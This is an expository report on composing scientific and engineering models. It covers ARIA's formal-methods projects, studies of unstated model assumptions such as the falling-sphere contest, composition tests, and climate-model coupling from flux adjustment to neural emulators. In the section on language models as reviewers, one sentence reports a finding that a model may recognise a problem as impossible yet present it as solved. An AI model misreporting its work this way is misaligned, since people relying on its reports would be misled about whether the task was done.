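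*Nondeterministic Behaviours in Double Categorical Systems Theory* (Wang, 2025) defines a trajectory of a random system by joint distributions over all the steps so far, because separate probabilities for each step don't determine how likely a sequence is. Suppose a fan has a 50 per cent chance of being on in any given minute. The chance that it runs for ten minutes in a row is about 0.1 per cent if its state is set at random and independently each minute, but 50 per cent if it stays for ever in the state it started in. If ten minutes of running overheats the motor, calculating the risk of overheating requires the joint probabilities of the whole sequence.

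When a system becomes part of a larger one, its joint distribution has to combine with that of its surroundings. Wang uses the conditional product. Let y be the interface variables, x the variables inside the system and z those outside. If the two distributions agree on y, the combined distribution is

P(x, y, z) = P(x, y) · P(y, z) / P(y)

This is the only combination that agrees with both and makes x and z independent given y. Wang presents the independence as a modelling hypothesis that the system and its surroundings share information only through the interface.

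Suppose a model of a hospital's backup generator connects to the rest of the hospital model through a single variable, whether the mains supply has failed. During a power cut, the generator fails to start in 10 per cent of cases, and the technician cannot reach the building in 10 per cent. The conditional product gives a 1 per cent chance that both happen. But if floods cause both problems, the true chance could be as high as 10 per cent, and the two submodels would still match at the interface. Adding "flooded" to the interface variables would correct the result if somebody thought of floods and had data on them.

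The construction can also produce joint distributions that are inconsistent over time. The joint distribution for the first ten steps should match the one for the first eleven with the last step left out. Wang found simple examples in which the composite fails this test even though the trajectories used to build it pass, and he left finding conditions that prevent this failure to later work. He also suggested using conditional products to build joint trajectories for several subsystems from trajectories that agree at the interface.

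### Interdependent models and behavioural distance

Two of ARIA's theory projects address the call's remaining requests, for mixed models and for bounded distances. ULTIMATE, led by Radu Calinescu at the University of York, is about probabilistic model checking, in which a program calculates the probability that a random system has a given property. According to *Verification of Multi Model Stochastic Systems* (2026), existing tools cannot analyse several interdependent models of different types together. The project's software can represent and verify such collections, which may include Markov chains in discrete or continuous time, decision processes and games.

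For example, a model of a robot's battery might supply the probability of a power failure to a model of the robot's delivery route, while the route determines the load on the battery. Analysing the two together gives numbers that are consistent with both models, but it does not show that the battery model is accurate for the loads on this route. If its builders tested it only on flat floors and the route includes ramps, the answer may be wrong even if the joint analysis is done correctly.

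The other project, Monoidal Coalgebraic Metrics, is led by Filippo Bonchi at the University of Pisa. A behavioural distance measures how differently two systems behave. *Coalgebraic Behavioral Metrics* (Bonchi, 2018) describes general ways to construct such distances, which usually generalise exact bisimulation. One ingredient is a distance between probability distributions, defined as the smallest total of probability moved times distance moved that turns one distribution into the other. If a device fails with probability 0.10 and its model fails with probability 0.12, and "working" and "failed" are at distance 1, the two distributions are 0.02 apart. *Up-To Techniques for Behavioural Metrics via Fibrations* (Bonchi, König and Petrişan) develops shortcuts for proving bounds on behavioural distances.

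Both works predate the programme. With ARIA's support, the Pisa group and its collaborators have published *The calculus of neo-Peircean relations* (2025), *A Diagrammatic Basis for Computer Programming* (2025) and *Convex Biproducts, Stochastic Matrices and Tape Diagrams* (2026). These papers develop algebras and diagram languages for relations, programs and probabilities, which could serve as a basis for a theory of distance between assembled systems.

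A group around Fabio Zanasi at University College London has produced results on the distance itself. *Quantitative Monoidal Algebra* (Lobbia, Różowski and colleagues, 2024) sets out rules for distances between string diagrams, which are drawings of boxes and wires that obey exact algebraic laws. If distances add, the framework implies that replacing one box with another at distance 0.1, and a second box with another at distance 0.2, changes the whole diagram by at most 0.3.

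As with the Wasserstein distance, this simple addition works only because no box may enlarge a distance. The device that multiplies its input by 10 breaks that restriction, unless the modeller measures its output on a scale ten times as coarse. This rescaling works in a chain, but in a loop the signal returns to its starting point, where it must be measured on the original scale, so the gain reappears.

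*A Diagrammatic Axiomatisation of Behavioural Distance of Nondeterministic Processes* (2026) gives a sound and complete set of rules, meaning that they derive all true bounds on behavioural distance and no false ones. ARIA asked for this under "approximation" in its call, but the rules apply to charts, which are simple diagrams of states and labelled steps without probabilities or physical quantities. Nothing comparable yet covers systems that combine differential equations, random events and people.

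### What a wiring certificate leaves out

The main benefit for validity regions is that nobody can leave out an interface obligation by accident. The wiring certificate is a premise of the composition rule, so a proof about the composite is incomplete without it. If the resistor's assumption had been the limit of the Ohm's-law model, the high-pass filter that failed on the breadboard could not have received a valid wiring certificate.

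However, an obligation exists only where there is a wire. One of Libkind and Myers's basic ideas is that a system interacts with its environment only through its interface. This is an assumption about how people describe systems, and a real system can violate it. For example, heat pumps on the same street affect one another through the supply voltage whether or not the diagram includes a wire for it, so silent shrinkage can occur even when every certificate is valid.

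All the rules relate models to other models. The map from the 100-layer tank to the simple tank is a theorem about two sets of equations. No similar theorem could link the equations to a real tank, because a real tank is not a mathematical object. ARIA raises a version of this problem when it notes that people who did not produce a proof need good reason to believe that the proof is about the system in front of them. For models of the climate, epidemics or the economy, ARIA suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. The gap between model and system is usually narrower in software, because a program is itself a formal object, so success in cybersecurity would be only limited evidence that the approach would work for hospitals or power grids.

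One of ARIA's three partial answers is auditing. As machines take over the search for proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, so ARIA funds tools that show people edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. Such a tool could prompt its user to check whether the heat pump's output depends on anything besides the outdoor temperature. This would help only if the tool or its user could identify voltage as a possible factor.

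Another is imprecise probability, which represents uncertainty with a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The guarantee must then hold for every distribution in the set. This can cover causes that nobody has named. Suppose the maker of the heat pump had promised only that its output is somewhere between 85 and 100 per cent of 6 + 0.1T kW. The condition for keeping the house at 18 °C would be

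0.3(18 − T) ≤ 0.85(6 + 0.1T)

which holds for T of about 0.8 °C or more. The true region during the voltage drop begins at 0 °C, so the derived region would be safe although no contract mentions voltage. But somebody has to choose the 85 per cent, and a drop of 20 per cent would defeat it. Wide margins in every submodel could also leave the composite with hardly any region.

An unknown quantity needs a name when several parts depend on it. If two pumps share one supply, for example, their unknown outputs rise and fall together. A composite that lets each output vary independently between 85 and 100 per cent includes combinations that cannot occur, so its validity region may be smaller than necessary. Wang's theory can track such shared unknowns, an idea he takes from Jack Liell-Cock and Sam Staton.

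The remaining answer is run-time monitoring, which compares observations with the world model's predictions. On the cold evening in the example, the model predicts that the house stays at 18 °C, while a thermometer in the living room would show about 16 °C. A monitor could report the mismatch even if the cause were unknown. By then the house is already cold, so monitoring protects people only if the system has time to switch to something safer.

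### What exists as software

ULTIMATE has a working tool for probabilistic models. Capucci and Myers focus on the algebra and leave practical implementations to future work, along with guarantees beyond staying in a safe set of states. Wang mentions CatColab, the Topos Institute's online environment for building formal models together, and describes using such compositional modelling for safer AI as still hypothetical.

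In its 2026 thesis, ARIA describes a database that would accept a change to a model only if the necessary proofs came with it, and would recheck only what the change affects. If someone replaced the pump's model, the database could check the new pump's certificate and the wiring certificates that involve it, and report which condition failed. As of May 2026, these were desired features.

The languages that such a database would store are also unfinished. ARIA wants the theory projects to produce a single definition of them, about as long as a dissertation. It lists 22 projects, 15 active and 7 closed.

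## Experiments on finding a model's unstated conditions

The contract rule, the error bounds and the wiring certificates all start from conditions someone has written down, and no calculation can recover a condition the builder left out. In 2005 three researchers at the University of Virginia ran a small contest to see how many conditions people leave out.

### Twenty-nine conditions on a falling sphere

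*A Case Study of Model Context for Simulation Composability and Reusability* (Spiegel, Reynolds and Brogan, 2005) examines a seemingly simple model of a perfectly smooth sphere falling through a fluid. The model calculates the sphere's position and speed until it hits the ground and stays there. It accounts for gravity, buoyancy and drag, using a different drag formula for each range of the Reynolds number.

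Nine students and faculty members competed for a small prize. Each received a written description of the model and had to list every situation in which reusing it, or coupling it to another model, might give invalid results. They could ignore numerical methods and assume that the software would connect. After two weeks the researchers merged the entries, discussed them with the contestants and others, and produced a master list of 29 conditions. The three best entries contained 21, 19 and 16 of these (72, 66 and 55 per cent).

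Every participant missed several conditions that others had found, so combining the entries helped. The researchers had noticed something similar before the contest, when different groups compiled lists: a group tended to leave out the assumptions its own members shared, and another group would then find them. This is a reason to have outsiders review a submodel's declared region.

Spiegel and colleagues sorted the 29 conditions into three classes:

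| Class | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant | 19 | The sphere stays smooth and keeps its mass; the fluid's density is constant; the Earth does not rotate |
| Dynamic | 3 | The speed is well below that of sound; the Reynolds number stays between 0.01 and 10 million |
| Inter-object | 7 | The sphere does not dissolve in the fluid or heat it; the sphere does not bounce off the ground |

A user has to check an invariant condition only once if the builder guarantees that it cannot change. Dynamic conditions need a new check whenever the sphere's position or speed changes. A program can run these checks during a simulation because the model calculates both quantities. But the model has no variable for the sphere's roughness or the Earth's rotation, so a range check on its variables would miss most of the listed conditions.

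Ordinary objects violate some of the conditions. Drag changes abruptly at a certain Reynolds number, which the dimples on a golf ball lower from about 400,000 to 40,000, so the model needs a new drag formula. A cannonball fired at 800 metres per second breaks three conditions by moving sideways, exceeding the speed of sound and climbing into thinner air. Other conditions sound far-fetched, such as the requirement that the sphere be much larger than the Planck length, the tiny scale at which quantum effects on gravity are expected to matter.

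### What coupling removes

One inter-object condition is that the system is closed, meaning that the Earth, the sphere and the fluid interact with no other objects. Coupling the model to another removes this condition. Spiegel and colleagues point out that the modeller must then replace it with a description of how each pair of object types interacts.

The number of pairs grows quickly. Ten submodels, each with three types of object, have 405 pairs whose members come from different submodels. The team that builds a submodel can examine the pairs inside it, but no particular team is responsible for these 405.

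In practice, modellers describe the interactions they know about and assume that no other pairs interact. Spiegel and colleagues warn that this default can cause trouble when somebody overlooks a new pair. The composite then rules out any effect between the two, although nobody has considered whether one exists. The heat pumps that lowered one another's supply voltage are an example.

The researchers suggest that a library could state some conditions once for all its components, such as that none is subject to relativity or Brownian motion. This would shorten the individual lists, but someone would still have to think of each condition. They also suggest validity descriptions for cases where only a few conditions are relaxed.

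### How much the contest can show

The study covers one model and nine people (the acknowledgements thank ten), so 72 per cent is not an estimate of how engineers perform in general. Participants were scored on the number of conditions they found, not their importance, so forgetting the Planck length counted as much as forgetting that the fluid's temperature must be constant. The total also depends on how finely the conditions are divided. "Closed system" counts as one, but it excludes magnets, strings and every other outside influence. Finally, the participants worked from a description of somebody else's model. Its builder might have found more conditions, or might have been too used to the assumptions to notice them.

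The master list of 29 conditions is probably incomplete, and Spiegel and colleagues do not claim otherwise. None of the conditions limits how quickly the sphere's speed may change. Drag formulas of this kind usually come from spheres moving at a steady speed, but the drag on an accelerating sphere also depends on its earlier motion. If the full list is longer, the best participant found less than 72 per cent of it.

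### Testing whether old properties survive

Modellers rarely state all their assumptions, so in *Towards Semantic Model Composition via Experiments*, Peng, Ewald and Uhrmacher (2014) looked for the effects of those assumptions on a model's behaviour. In their method, each model comes with a list of properties and the parameter ranges in which its builder found that they hold. When somebody combines two models, a program intersects these ranges to derive a region for the combined model, then samples points from that region. It simulates the combined model repeatedly at each point and tests whether each property still holds with a probability of at least 0.8.

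They tried this on Lotka–Volterra models, which describe a predator and its prey:

dN₁/dt = N₁(b − kN₁ − aN₂)

dN₂/dt = N₂(−d + cN₁)

Here N₁ is the number of prey and N₂ the number of predators. The prey are born at rate b and compete with one another at rate k, the predators die at rate d, and a and c measure the effect of hunting on each species. The simulations treated births and deaths as random events.

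Each original model had three properties, each in its own range of parameters: both species survive; the prey die out and then the predators do; and the prey recover faster when both populations start small. Peng and colleagues built three combinations from two models each, which gave 18 properties to check, with ten samples for each. In the detailed results, 13 properties held in every sample and five failed at least once:

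| Combination | Failures |
|---|---|
| Wolves and foxes both hunt rabbits | None |
| Wolves hunt rabbits and sheep | Survival failed in 7 of 10 samples for wolves and rabbits, and in 9 of 10 for wolves and sheep; faster recovery of one prey species failed in 1 of 10 |
| Wolves hunt foxes, which hunt rabbits | Survival of wolves and foxes failed in 5 of 10 samples; extinction of rabbits and then foxes failed in 10 of 10 |

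(The paper's summary of the food chain implies one more failure.)

A person still has to interpret the failures. When wolves have two kinds of prey, the weaker prey may well die out in reality, so the composite could be correct even though it loses the old property. The failures in the food-chain composite led Peng and colleagues to doubt the composition itself, because real wolves would also eat the rabbits. That composite has no rule for this, although the team had already built a separate model of wolves hunting rabbits.

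The combination that passed all its checks is also missing an interaction. Its wolves and foxes compete for rabbits, but the wolves never hunt the foxes, although the team had a model of that too. This omission didn't make any of the old properties fail, so passing these tests is weak evidence that no interaction is missing.

Ten samples may also be too few to find a failure. If a property fails in 10 per cent of the region, ten random samples will miss every failure about 35 per cent of the time. This falls to about 6 per cent if the property fails in a quarter of the region. Peng and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily near the edges of the region.

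### Looking for evidence against a composition

Szabo, in her thesis work with Yong Meng Teo, searched for evidence that a composition is invalid. She reasoned that most possible compositions are invalid and that it is cheaper to reject a bad one than to confirm a good one. (The first of these premises comes from experience and not from a count.) Her software applies four tests, roughly in order of cost, and stops as soon as the composition fails:

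- It compares the data each component sends with the data its neighbour accepts.
- A model checker examines every order in which the components could act, ignoring time, and looks for deadlocks and other logical faults.
- Simulations with realistic delays check the same kinds of property over time.
- The software compares a run of the composite with a run of a reference model.

Szabo tested the comparison with a reference model on valid and invalid versions of a single-server queue, an 11-component computing grid, and a battle between a tank and a troop of soldiers. The software accepted all three valid versions and rejected all three invalid ones, taking 2 to 22 seconds for each. The fault in the invalid queue and grid was that some components handled two classes of job. Szabo had prepared all the faults, so the result is weak evidence of how often the software would catch an accidental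 one.

All four tests together took under eight minutes for a chain of 1,000 simple queues. More complicated interactions took far longer to check. The model checker had to examine 3,475 states for one tank against one troop. For ten tanks against ten troops, when any could attack any other, it had to examine about 5.5 million states and took 27 minutes.

The tests can miss unstated conditions in two ways. First, the software ignores a component's restriction on any quantity that its neighbour's description does not mention. If a boiler's description did not mention temperature, for example, the check would ignore the pump's 60 °C limit, whereas the contract rule would make that limit a condition on the composite. Second, the software builds the reference model from ideal versions of each component, supplied by experts, and joins them in the same way as the components under test. If the composite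 lacks an interaction because nobody drew the connection, the reference model lacks it too.

Szabo and Teo's later paper *An analysis of the cost of validating semantic composability* (2012) describes the trade-off between accuracy and cost as poorly understood. They also studied emergent properties, which arise only from the interaction of the parts. Their paper *An Integrated Approach for the Validation of Emergence in Component-Based Simulation Models* (2012) notes that looking for these properties after a simulation has finished requires prior knowledge.

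### Validity as making the same decision

A model's region can also depend on what its users do with the output. *Decision Oriented Technique (DOTechnique)*, by Biglari and Denil, counts a simple model as valid wherever it leads to the same decision as a more detailed one:

V = {x : D(m_s(x)) = D(m_h(x))}

Here x is a situation, m_s the simple model, m_h the detailed model, and D the procedure that turns a prediction into a decision. The two predictions can differ as long as they lead to the same decision.

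Biglari and Denil's test case is a car on a three-lane highway with six other cars around it. In the simple model, each car keeps a constant acceleration, while the detailed model simulates a controller for every car. For each neighbouring car, a program uses binary search to find the distance at which the two models start to give the same decision on whether to change lanes, then repeats the search for speed and acceleration. The result is a plotted region of positions, speeds and accelerations. Biglari and Denil did not test this region on further cases, and they acknowledge that one case study is not enough to generalise from.

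Knowledge of physics can reduce the number of tests. If a machine weighing 15,220 kg cannot brake safely on a slope of 19 degrees, a heavier one on the same slope can't either. But this reasoning, like binary search, requires the region to have a single edge in each direction. Suppose the two models agree at every distance above 60 metres except between 95 and 100. A binary search between 30 and 150 metres tests 90 first, finds agreement, and then tests only shorter distances, so it would report everything above 60 metres as valid, including the distances between 95 and 100.

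If neither model includes rain, they may produce the same wrong decision on a wet road, and the search will count that situation as valid.

Intersecting the regions found this way does not reliably give the region where the simplified submodels are valid together, even when no variables are missing. Suppose the car changes lanes when the predicted gap ahead falls below 30 metres, and the detailed models predict 34. Simplifying the model of the car in front lowers the prediction by 3 metres, and so does simplifying the model of the car itself. With either simplification alone, the predicted gap is 31 metres and the car stays in its lane, but with both it is 28 metres and the car changes lanes.

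### Can language models list the missing conditions?

Language models could plausibly review a submodel for unstated assumptions, because they encode a great deal of physics and engineering knowledge and are outside the team that built it. But there is little evidence of how well they do this. Searches of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no study that gave a language model a scientific or engineering model and measured how many of that model's unstated assumptions the language model could list.

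The closest result is in software, where *HiddenLens* (2026) uses a language model to detect hidden assumptions in written requirements. It reaches an F1 score of 0.79, compared with about 0.46 for a keyword search. F1 combines the share of reported assumptions that are real with the share of real assumptions that the system reports, so a score of 0.79 is compatible with missing up to 35 per cent of the real assumptions. The system begins by picking out ambiguous words, which would not help much with the falling sphere, because no ambiguous word in the description points to the rotation of the Earth.

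*AssumptionMiner* (2026) gives a language model a piece of AI-written code and asks it to list every design decision that the original request did not require, with a realistic alternative for each. The same question could be useful for physical models, but the prompt's six categories, such as input format and storage, are specific to software. For medical devices, *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025) cites UACFinder, a tool from 2020 that searches design models for signs of unspecified assumptions.

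Language models can also help collect conditions that authors did write down. In *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026), language models answered questions about published agent-based models, and in the examples shown, their answers were broadly similar in content to a person's. This could make it faster to write declared regions for old models, but those regions would include only conditions already in the text.

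An AI system that can run experiments might discover a missing variable instead of guessing it. *Unsatz* (2026) tests this on simulated systems whose structure the AI has to work out for itself. The best of nine language models solved 48 of 80. Even when the models correctly identified the hidden states or the network of interactions, they sometimes wrote inadequate equations for them. They also accepted changes that improved the fit to existing data instead of testing the equations where they were likely to fail. Finding the edge of a validity region requires that kind of test.

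Skill at solving physics problems is different from skill at finding unstated conditions. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) had experts audit six benchmarks, and they found ill-defined questions and cases where the question writers had left out assumptions that a solver needed. Correcting the materials and the grading raised the score on one benchmark from 61.0 to 87.2 per cent, so the models were better at physics than the original scores had suggested. A reviewer must also report what it notices. According to *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it* (2026), a model may recognise that a problem is impossible and still present it as solved.

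Spiegel and colleagues proposed their falling-sphere example as a test for any method of finding conditions. A current language model might well name most of the 29 conditions, but the list has been public for two decades, so a high score could come from memory.

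## Coupling tests with climate models and other simulators

Climate modellers have been joining separately tested models since the late 1960s, and no other field has a longer record of the results. An atmosphere model calculates winds, clouds and rain, and an ocean model calculates currents, temperature and salt. The ocean model passes its surface temperature to the atmosphere model. The atmosphere model returns fluxes, which are the heat, fresh water and wind drag that reach each square metre of sea. Modellers test either model alone by replacing the other with observations.

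### Why good models drifted

By the 1980s many atmosphere and ocean models did well when tested separately, but once coupled they usually drifted over years or decades into a climate far from the real one. Sausen, Barthel and Hasselmann (1988), in *Coupled ocean-atmosphere models with flux correction*, joined a global ocean model to a simple atmosphere model. The average surface temperature, initially 16.1 °C, fell by 1.9 °C in ten years and by 4.1 °C in a hundred. Their atmosphere model was crude, so the size of this drift is not typical, but they noted that carefully tested models also regularly drifted when coupled.

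They illustrated the problem with a model that has only two temperatures, T_A for the atmosphere and T_O for the ocean:

C_A dT_A/dt = R_A − λ_A T_A + k(T_O − T_A)

C_O dT_O/dt = R_O − λ_O T_O − k(T_O − T_A)

Here C is a heat capacity, R the absorbed sunlight, λT the heat lost to space, and k(T_O − T_A) the heat that flows from the ocean to the atmosphere. The true temperatures are 286 and 288 kelvin. Sausen and colleagues then set the heat-loss rates λ too low, by about 1 per cent for the atmosphere and 2 per cent for the ocean. When they tested each submodel with the other fixed at its true temperature, the errors were 0.12 and 0.20 kelvin. In the coupled model, the errors were 9.6 and 9.9 kelvin.

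The separate tests gave small errors because each held the other component's temperature fixed. The faulty loss rate leaves the ocean with a surplus of about 2 watts per square metre. If the atmosphere stays at 286 kelvin, each degree of ocean warming sends another 10 watts into it, so a fifth of a degree removes the surplus. In the coupled model the atmosphere warms too, and the exchange only moves heat between the two. They must warm by about 4 degrees for the combined surplus of about 3.4 watts to escape to space. At 290 kelvin the model's sea ice begins to melt, and the darker ocean absorbs up to 5 watts more sunlight, which adds another 6 degrees.

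The product of the gains is 0.92 while the ice is intact, which satisfies the small-gain condition, but rises to 1.02 while the ice melts, which violates it. Someone who knew the gains could have predicted the behavior over the first 4 degrees, and the danger beyond them, without coupling the submodels.

### Corrections at the interface

Modellers stopped the drift with flux adjustments, which are artificial amounts of heat and fresh water added where the two models meet. Shackley, Risbey and colleagues (1999) describe in *Adjusting to Policy Expectations in Climate Change Modeling* how the US Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory (GFDL) calculated them. The laboratory ran the atmosphere model with observed sea temperatures and recorded the fluxes it produced. It then ran the ocean model with its surface held close to observations and recorded the fluxes needed to keep it there. For each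 place and season, the laboratory used the difference between the two sets of fluxes as a correction, which was the same in every year of the coupled run.

In the two-temperature example, the atmosphere takes up 18.8 watts per square metre and the ocean gives off 22.0 when each is tested separately. Correcting for this mismatch returns both submodels to their temperatures in those tests. In the larger model of Sausen and colleagues, the correction kept average atmospheric temperatures within 0.01 °C of their starting values for a century.

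Sausen and colleagues argued that the method is legitimate because climate research is mostly about changes, and a constant correction cancels when one run is subtracted from another. They tested this by lowering the atmosphere's heat loss by 2 per cent, much as greenhouse gases would. The atmosphere warmed by 9.1 kelvin in the fault-free model and by 9.2 kelvin in the adjusted model. It warmed by only 3.5 kelvin in the unadjusted model, because the ice there had already melted.

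This argument requires the errors to be small. In practice, the adjustments were often as large as the models' own annual mean fluxes, according to the 2001 *Working Group I* report of the IPCC, the United Nations panel that assesses climate research. When Shackley and colleagues surveyed 19 climate modellers in 1995, none reported having tested whether the adjustments were small enough. The ocean's large-scale overturning circulation collapsed in GFDL's model when it ran without adjustments. The adjustments also broke the conservation of heat and water. They made the coupled model match today's climate by construction, so the match was no evidence that the parts fitted together.

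IPCC reports in 1990 and 1995 openly described flux adjustment as a problem, but people disagreed about how prominently to report it. At a 1995 meeting, an industry group proposed adding a box about flux adjustments to the IPCC's technical summary. The scientists present successfully opposed it because they thought it would exaggerate the issue. Shackley and colleagues suggest that fear of critics exploiting the issue influenced such decisions.

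### How later models did without adjustments

Seven of the 17 coupled models in a mid-1990s comparison used flux adjustments. A few years later, several models could run for centuries without them. In one of these, the British model HadCM3, errors in sea-surface temperature were generally below 2 °C. The IPCC's 2001 report attributes this progress to improvements in both the atmosphere and ocean submodels, which better simulated how heat moves around the globe. The IPCC (2007) reported that nearly all models had by then abandoned the adjustments and that their simulations of the ocean had still improved. Drift did not disappear, but Sen Gupta, Jourdain and colleagues (2013), in *Climate Drift in the CMIP5 Models*, found significantly less of it than in the previous generation of models.

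Some modellers object that the newer models contain a hidden adjustment, because their builders tuned uncertain parameters, such as those that control radiation, until the coupled climate was stable. This tuning at least conserves heat and water. But the builders used coupled runs to choose the submodels' parameters, so nobody had verified the final submodels separately in the strict sense.

The IPCC also noted that a flux imbalance much smaller than the accuracy of observations is enough to cause drift. Comparing an atmosphere model's fluxes with measurements therefore could not show that they were accurate enough for coupling, because the two models had to agree more closely than anyone could measure the real flux.

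### Offline and online tests

A global climate model divides the atmosphere into cells that are often 100 kilometres wide, far too large to represent individual storms. A parameterisation is a rule that estimates the combined effect of processes smaller than a cell from the average conditions in that cell. Researchers can train a neural network on output from a more detailed simulation to make this estimate.

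*Coupled online learning as a way to tackle instabilities and biases* (Rasp, 2019) distinguishes two ways of testing such a network. In an offline test, researchers give the network recorded inputs and compare its outputs with the recorded answers. In an online test, the network runs inside the climate model, where its heating and moistening of the air change its inputs at the next step.

When the network runs online, coupled to the climate model, a small error can produce a combination of temperature and humidity that never occurred in the training data. The network may then make a larger error, which moves the next input even further from the training data. Offline tests cannot detect this because every input comes from a simulation that the network did not influence. Ordinary training has the same limitation because, as *Navigating the Noise* (2023) points out, it receives no information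 about how the network and the climate model affect each other.

Early neural networks for storms showed how much results could differ between testing a network separately and running it inside a climate model. Rasp and colleagues (2018) trained one on a simulated planet covered entirely by ocean, and after much tuning it ran stably in a climate model for several years. Brenowitz, Beucler and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting and Stabilizing Machine-Learning Parametrizations of Convection*, compared it with a network of the same design whose training simulation represented storms with 32 columns per grid cell instead of 8. The second network, which had been tuned less, crashed the climate model in every run, after 2 to 15 days. A network that Brenowitz and Bretherton had trained on a different simulation crashed after six days, although such networks could be accurate when tested in a single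 column of air.

To find the cause, Brenowitz and colleagues measured how much small changes to each input altered each network's output. They combined these responses with simplified equations for gravity waves, in which buoyancy makes air rise and sink, and calculated which waves would grow. The networks that crashed amplified waves travelling faster than 5 metres per second. They suspect that these waves push the inputs to the edge of the training data, where the network has to extrapolate and may return extreme heating rates.

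Removing the temperature and humidity of the upper atmosphere from the inputs fixed the network that crashed after six days. Storms carry moisture upwards, so humid air at high altitude is a good sign of rain below. This correlation improves the network's predictions in an offline test. Online, high humidity causes the network to produce rain, which creates a feedback that does not exist in nature. In the wave calculation, removing only one of the two inputs left growing waves with speeds of 50 to 100 metres per second. After both were removed, the fastest-growing wave moved at about 1 metre per second, and the coupled model was stable.

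The same treatment failed for the network trained with 32 columns. Brenowitz and colleagues instead gave it 128 randomly altered copies of each input and averaged the results. With alterations of up to 15 per cent, no run lasted more than 21 days, but with 20 per cent some lasted longer. The wave calculation had put this change at about 16 per cent. The researchers warn that the averaging is not a general remedy, because large alterations also take the inputs outside the training data. The wave calculation is more useful than the remedy because it indicated coupled behaviour without a run of the full climate model. But the researchers tried it on only a few networks, and already knew which of them crashed.

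Later work found other influences on stability, including the amount of training data. In a simple model of winds high above the equator, described in *Machine Learning for the Physics of Climate* (2024), a network trained on 100 years of data reproduced the winds' regular reversals, while one trained on 18 months became unstable. *Interpretable multiscale Machine Learning-Based Parameterizations of Convection for ICON* (2023) again found that a network with fewer inputs was more stable, and notes that researchers often find stable networks by trial and error. *climt-paraformer* (2026) still reports unstable runs. Its version with the longest memory of past conditions did worst both offline and online, so a poor offline score can still be a useful warning of poor online performance.

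### Training the parts separately and then together

Neural networks called emulators, which imitate an existing climate model, can now also replace whole atmosphere and ocean models. *SamudrACE* (Duncan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) couples an atmosphere emulator, ACE2, to an ocean emulator, Samudra. ACE2 takes 20 six-hour steps while the sea temperature and ice cover stay fixed. The software averages ACE2's fluxes over those five days, and Samudra uses the averages to take one five-day step. ACE2 then continues with the new sea temperature and ice cover.

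The team first trained each emulator separately on 155 years of output from GFDL's climate model CM4, with correct inputs from the same records. Then it coupled them and trained them further in two stages:

| Stage | Error of the coupled emulators |
|---|---|
| After separate training | 0.23 |
| After training the ocean emulator while coupled to an unchanged atmosphere emulator | 0.052 |
| After training both together | 0.048 |

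The error is an average over all variables, scaled to be comparable. For surface temperature alone, retraining the ocean emulator reduced the error in the long-term average from 2.27 to 0.36 kelvin, with much of the improvement coming after a single pass through the data. The final system runs stably for 200 years, with errors similar to those of its parts tested alone. All these errors are measured against CM4, so they don't include CM4's own errors in simulating the real climate.

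Much of the initial error arose because the team had aligned the atmosphere's fluxes with the end of each five-day period, while the ocean records were five-day averages, which best describe the middle. Correcting the alignment removed the large errors in sea temperature that had appeared when the team coupled the models. The team still used the old alignment for its main results because the corrected version produced slightly worse maps of average temperature and rainfall. The corrected version also produced weaker El Niño events, the irregular warmings of the tropical Pacific that arise from the interaction of ocean and atmosphere.

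*Stochastic Emulation of a Fully Coupled Preindustrial E3SMv3 Simulation* (Wu, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to another climate model, E3SMv3, and added randomness to the atmosphere emulator. The coupled system ran for 500 years without drift. Its average surface temperatures differed from E3SMv3's by 0.62 kelvin, while E3SMv3's sea-surface temperatures differed from observations by 1.13 kelvin.

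Joint training did not remove every coupling error. In the Nordic Seas, the ocean emulator's error in average sea temperature was 0.15 kelvin when it received correct atmospheric conditions, but 2.1 kelvin in the coupled system. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to the position of the ice edge. Correct atmospheric conditions keep moving a misplaced edge back toward its correct position, but in the coupled system the misplaced edge changes the heat flux, which moves the edge further away. The same error appeared in repeated runs and when training started from different random values.

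They also trained two versions without randomness in the atmosphere that differed only in those starting values. One produced plausible El Niño events. In the other, the events recurred at nearly regular intervals of about three years, and the corresponding peak in its spectrum was 6.6 times as high as E3SMv3's. This faulty version nevertheless had slightly smaller errors in average temperature (0.66 versus 0.67 kelvin) and rainfall (0.37 versus 0.41 mm per day), so a validation test based only on averages would have ranked it above the plausible one.

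### Joining the parts without retraining

Retraining the parts together makes it harder to replace one of them later. *ACE2-NEMO* (Antonio, Strommen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ACE2 could work as a general-purpose component by coupling it, without retraining, to NEMO, an ocean model based on physical equations.

The sea level initially fell by about a metre per year, partly because river inflow came from a fixed table instead of the simulated rain, so the fresh water did not balance. The researchers forced it to balance at every step, which is a kind of flux adjustment. Over many icy areas, the direction of ACE2's heat flux was also inconsistent with the temperature difference between air and ice, so they calculated the flux with a standard formula instead. Near some coasts, very large heat fluxes made the ice so thick that the model crashed. The researchers removed the heat fluxes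 there, which affected about 3 per cent of the ice area.

Some of these problems may come from variables that have the same name in both models but different definitions. NEMO defines the sea-ice fraction as a share of the ocean in a cell, while ACE2 defines it as a share of the whole cell. NEMO also supplies the bulk temperature of the ice, but ACE2 may require its surface temperature.

With these repairs, the model ran stably for at least 100 years and produced realistic averages. But its El Niño variations were very weak and statistically indistinguishable from a simple random process. The winds responded too weakly to differences in sea temperature in ACE2-NEMO, but realistically in SamudrACE. Antonio and colleagues suggest that joint training may have taught ACE2 this feedback. The two systems also differ in their ocean models and training data, so the comparison does not isolate the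 effect of joint training.

*FASST* (2026) also couples separately trained atmosphere and sea-ice emulators to a physics-based ocean model. Its atmosphere emulator does not take its previous output as input, so its errors can accumulate only through the ocean or the ice.

### When the exchange itself causes the error

Two simulators can each be correct alone and still give a wrong result when coupled. In co-simulation, which is common in industry, separate simulators run together but exchange values only at set times. Between exchanges, each must extrapolate its input, for example by holding the last value constant. The survey *Co-simulation* (2017) explains that researchers studying the stability of the exchange commonly assume that every simulator solves its own equations exactly.

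*Convergence of explicitly coupled Simulation Tools (Cosimulations)* (2017) tested two coupled simulators on a weight that swings on a spring without friction. One calculated the spring's force from the weight's speed, and the other calculated the speed from the force. The interval between exchanges started at 0.2 and was halved repeatedly. With inputs held constant between exchanges, the error shrank in proportion to the interval, but no interval made the simulation stable. With inputs extrapolated along a straight line, the error shrank with the square of the interval, but the simulation was still unstable.

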